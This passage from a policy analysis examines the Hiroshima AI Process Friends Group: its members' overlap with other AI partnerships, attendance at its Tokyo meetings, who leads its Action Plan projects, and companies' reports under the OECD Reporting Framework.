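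Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining several groups at once. Within about three weeks in mid-2026 it joined two American partnerships and WAICO, and it also takes part in the Friends Group. Governments like Kazakhstan's seem to want training, investment and a say in every group, and neither Japan nor China appears to require them to stay out of the others.

Joining the Friends Group creates no new legal duties, so a government gives up little by also joining WAICO. Membership in both is therefore weak evidence of which side it would take if it had to choose. Many countries can deal with both leading powers even while those powers are rivals. A case in which WAICO and the G7 recommended conflicting rules would be better evidence, but WAICO is too new for that to have happened.

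## What members have done since joining

Most members have done little in public through the Friends Group. About half attended its March 2026 meeting, and only four governments lead projects in its Action Plan. Organisations in eleven member countries have reported on how they apply the Code of Conduct, but that was the organisations' own choice.

### Attendance at the two Tokyo meetings

| | February 2025 | March 2026 |
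| --- | --- | --- |
| Members at the time | 55 | 66 |
| Members present | About 40 | 34 |
| Share present | About 73% | 52% |
| Rank of officials | Mostly heads of ministry bureaus | Nine countries at ministerial level |
| Partners' Community | Launched with 16 organisations | 32 of 38 organisations present |

Fewer governments attended the second meeting than the first, although the group had gained 11 members in between. The attendance figure in MIC's March 2025 slides, "about 40", is rounded, but the share of members present clearly fell.

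More senior people attended the second meeting than the first. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had announced a "ministerial meeting", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*, but 25 of the 34 governments sent only lower-ranking officials. MIC also seems to use "ministerial level" loosely, since the only Norwegian it names is a state secretary, a rank below minister.

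The first meeting consisted mostly of presentations. On the first day, participants heard from the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency, JICA, and learned about the new Reporting Framework. On the second, governments presented their AI policies and discussed risks and global governance. MIC also announced the Partners' Community that day.

The second meeting had more time for discussion. Participants split into four rooms for about three hours to talk about AI governance and the use of AI in society. The OECD announced a pilot of a revised Reporting Framework, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries. The meeting ended with the Action Plan.

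The Philippine officials who took part in the meeting probably came as members. MIC's slides of 16 February 2026, a month earlier, list the Philippines, Senegal and Peru as new members, which brought the group to 62.

Attendance is a limited measure of members' activity because they can also work together remotely. MIC's December 2025 slides mention regular exchanges of information but give no dates or attendance figures.

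### Who leads the projects

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group divides its Action Plan for the year starting in March 2026 into seven projects and names the leads for each. There are 26 different leads: 11 companies, four international organisations, ministries or agencies of four member governments, and seven others, including JICA, CAIDP and a South Korean school.

| Project | Member governments in the lead | Other leads |
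| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | Japan, Thailand | 1 |
| Seminars and roundtables on governance and transparency | Japan, Singapore, Egypt | 10 |
| Sharing information on governance through websites | None | 10 |
| Study of how governance frameworks fit together | Japan, Singapore | 1 |
| Sharing knowledge about the use of AI | Japan | 11 |
| AI Academy courses | Japan | 1 |
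| Programmes for young AI talent | None, but JICA takes part | 4 |

Japan helps lead five of the seven projects, and 62 of the 66 members lead none. Microsoft helps lead four, more than any government except Japan's.

These figures slightly understate government involvement. Thailand's foreign ministry plans a workshop to test the OECD's AI policy toolkit and gather views from Southeast Asia. The UK's Foreign Office is a co-host, but the plan does not name it as a lead. Governments can also take part in seminars that others run.

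Some of the companies' projects are not new. Autodesk's entry mostly lists past achievements, such as more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its products. Anthropic's entry describes documents it already publishes.

Other entries are specific enough for outsiders to check. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a workshop on modelling large-scale risks in the first half of 2026, and Adobe promised a seminar on tracing the origin of digital content in the second half. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea promised a working paper on how the Reporting Framework relates to governance in education. Egypt's communications ministry is a lead for seminars, but the annex does not describe its plans.

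### Singapore and Japan's comparison with ASEAN's AI guide

In one of the more concrete projects, Japan and Singapore are leading a comparison of the Code of Conduct with ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics. The work takes place under an ASEAN working group chaired by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

In February 2024, ASEAN published a guide for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for non-military purposes. Unlike the Code, the guide also advises governments, and an expanded version on generative AI recommends 17 policies to them. In slides from November 2025, Iida nevertheless considers the main content of the guide and the Code equivalent. Both the expanded guide and the Code cover incident reporting, security, the origin of AI-generated content, safety research and AI for the public good.

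The comparison would show which parts of the two texts correspond. A company working in both Japan and Southeast Asia could then see which of its practices satisfy both and what else it needs to do. Japan also wants to share what it has learned from applying the Code, so that the two texts work well together in practice.

MIC's 2025 work plan with ASEAN already included a comparison of the guide with the Code and with Japan's own guidelines for business, and the 2026 plan continues it. The Friends Group did not originate the project, and Japan and Singapore might well have done it without the group.

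Neither government appears to have published the comparison. Officials from both countries, including some from IMDA, met in Singapore on 19 May 2026 and discussed AI among other subjects, but MIC's *Results of First Singapore-Japan Digital Cooperation Dialogue* (2026) does not mention the project. The Action Plan runs until about March 2027, so the two governments still have time to finish the project.

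CAIDP has published the web page about the Hiroshima AI Process that it promised in the plan. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework in Paris on 28 May and discussed it at a side event during its ministerial meeting on 2 June. MIC then issued a Japanese guide for organisations reporting for the first time. It explains the questions, analyses earlier answers and includes a glossary.

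### Reports by organisations in member countries

Iida's slides show 20 reports from seven countries, but four more organisations had reported by late November 2025. The Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 in December, and CAIDP still gave that figure on 4 May 2026.

Reporting has since increased. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, and 44 organisations had reported at least once.

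| Country | Reports in Iida's slides | All reports for 2025 | Reports for 2026 | Different organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
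| Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 25 | 35 | 44 |

The last two columns assume that an American entry without a name is Google's second report.

All eleven countries with reporting organisations belong to the Friends Group, but the other 54 members have none. France had been a member since 2024 but had no reporting organisation until 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Those roles probably explain much of the increase there.

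Of the 25 organisations that reported for 2025, 16 reported again for 2026. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, were among the nine that did not, although all three had pledged to use the new version. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had made this pledge by the end of May, and about 20 of them had a 2026 report in the November table.

The Partners' Community has had some success in getting companies to report. All 12 companies among its 16 founders published a report in 2025. But 11 did so within two months of joining, so many had probably already planned to report.

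Governments do not submit or approve the reports, so a report is evidence of what a company chose to do and does not show whether its government kept a promise. Companies do not need to be based in a Friends Group country. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent review of the first 24 reports by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), eligibility depends on a country's links to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI or the OECD's recommendation on AI.

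A report also does not establish that the company follows the Code. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or for acting against what it reported, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

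Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Companies often did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning. They described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. The reports were difficult to compare because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered particular models while others covered the whole company.

Version 2.0 should make comparison easier because it has more multiple-choice questions and different questions for developers and users of AI. *Unmitigated?* also describes it as an improvement, although companies can still leave out their risks.

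### Whether voluntary membership matters

CAIDP supports the process but does not think voluntary commitments are enough. It is a lead on three projects in the Action Plan, and in June 2025 it called companies' first reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability". In the same statement, it asked G7 leaders for enforceable rules, including bans on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that escape human control.

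Ayako Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised Japan's government, is more optimistic about voluntary cooperation. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, she argues that summit declarations alone rarely produce lasting cooperation, and that repeated meetings, consultations and reporting helped participants build "a shared vocabulary and comparable practices". She points out that the OECD analysed the first reports, and that feedback from a pilot and outside groups then shaped version 2.0.

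Takemi is right that those running the process have learned from experience, but the evidence for a shared vocabulary is weaker. Another team at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 companies that had reported. According to Iida's summary, the companies found some terms ambiguous, were unsure which AI systems to cover and wanted a glossary. They did find reporting useful for organising information internally. The OECD's next review will be a better test, since it will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026, after the new version came out.

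Even if Takemi is right, she does not answer CAIDP's objection, because companies can use the same terms and still leave a person harmed by AI with no legal remedy. Most of her evidence is also about companies and officials at meetings, so it does little to show whether membership changes what governments do at home.

Japan has made the clearest use of the Hiroshima documents in national policy. According to Iida's slides, its AI Guidelines for Business draw on the Guiding Principles in a section on advanced AI. In December 2025, the government adopted a guideline under Article 13 of its AI Act, which MIC describes as consistent with the aims of international norms. But Japan helped write the Hiroshima documents and founded the group, so neither guideline is evidence that joining changes a government's policy.

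For other members, most of the evidence is about intentions. Iida's slides show that in June 2025 G7 leaders named the Friends Group among the initiatives they would use to coordinate AI partnerships with developing countries. Japan's October 2025 AI initiative with ASEAN includes plans to cooperate on AI strategies or legislation and to work more closely through the group, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither MIC's accounts of the two meetings nor the Action Plan mentions a member that changed a law or guideline because it had joined. Such a change could still have happened, since a ministry may borrow from the Code without saying so.

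Bogen and colleagues suggest that members could, without a new treaty, take good reports into account when they choose suppliers, partners or projects to fund. Companies would then have a commercial reason to report, and membership would affect how governments spend money.
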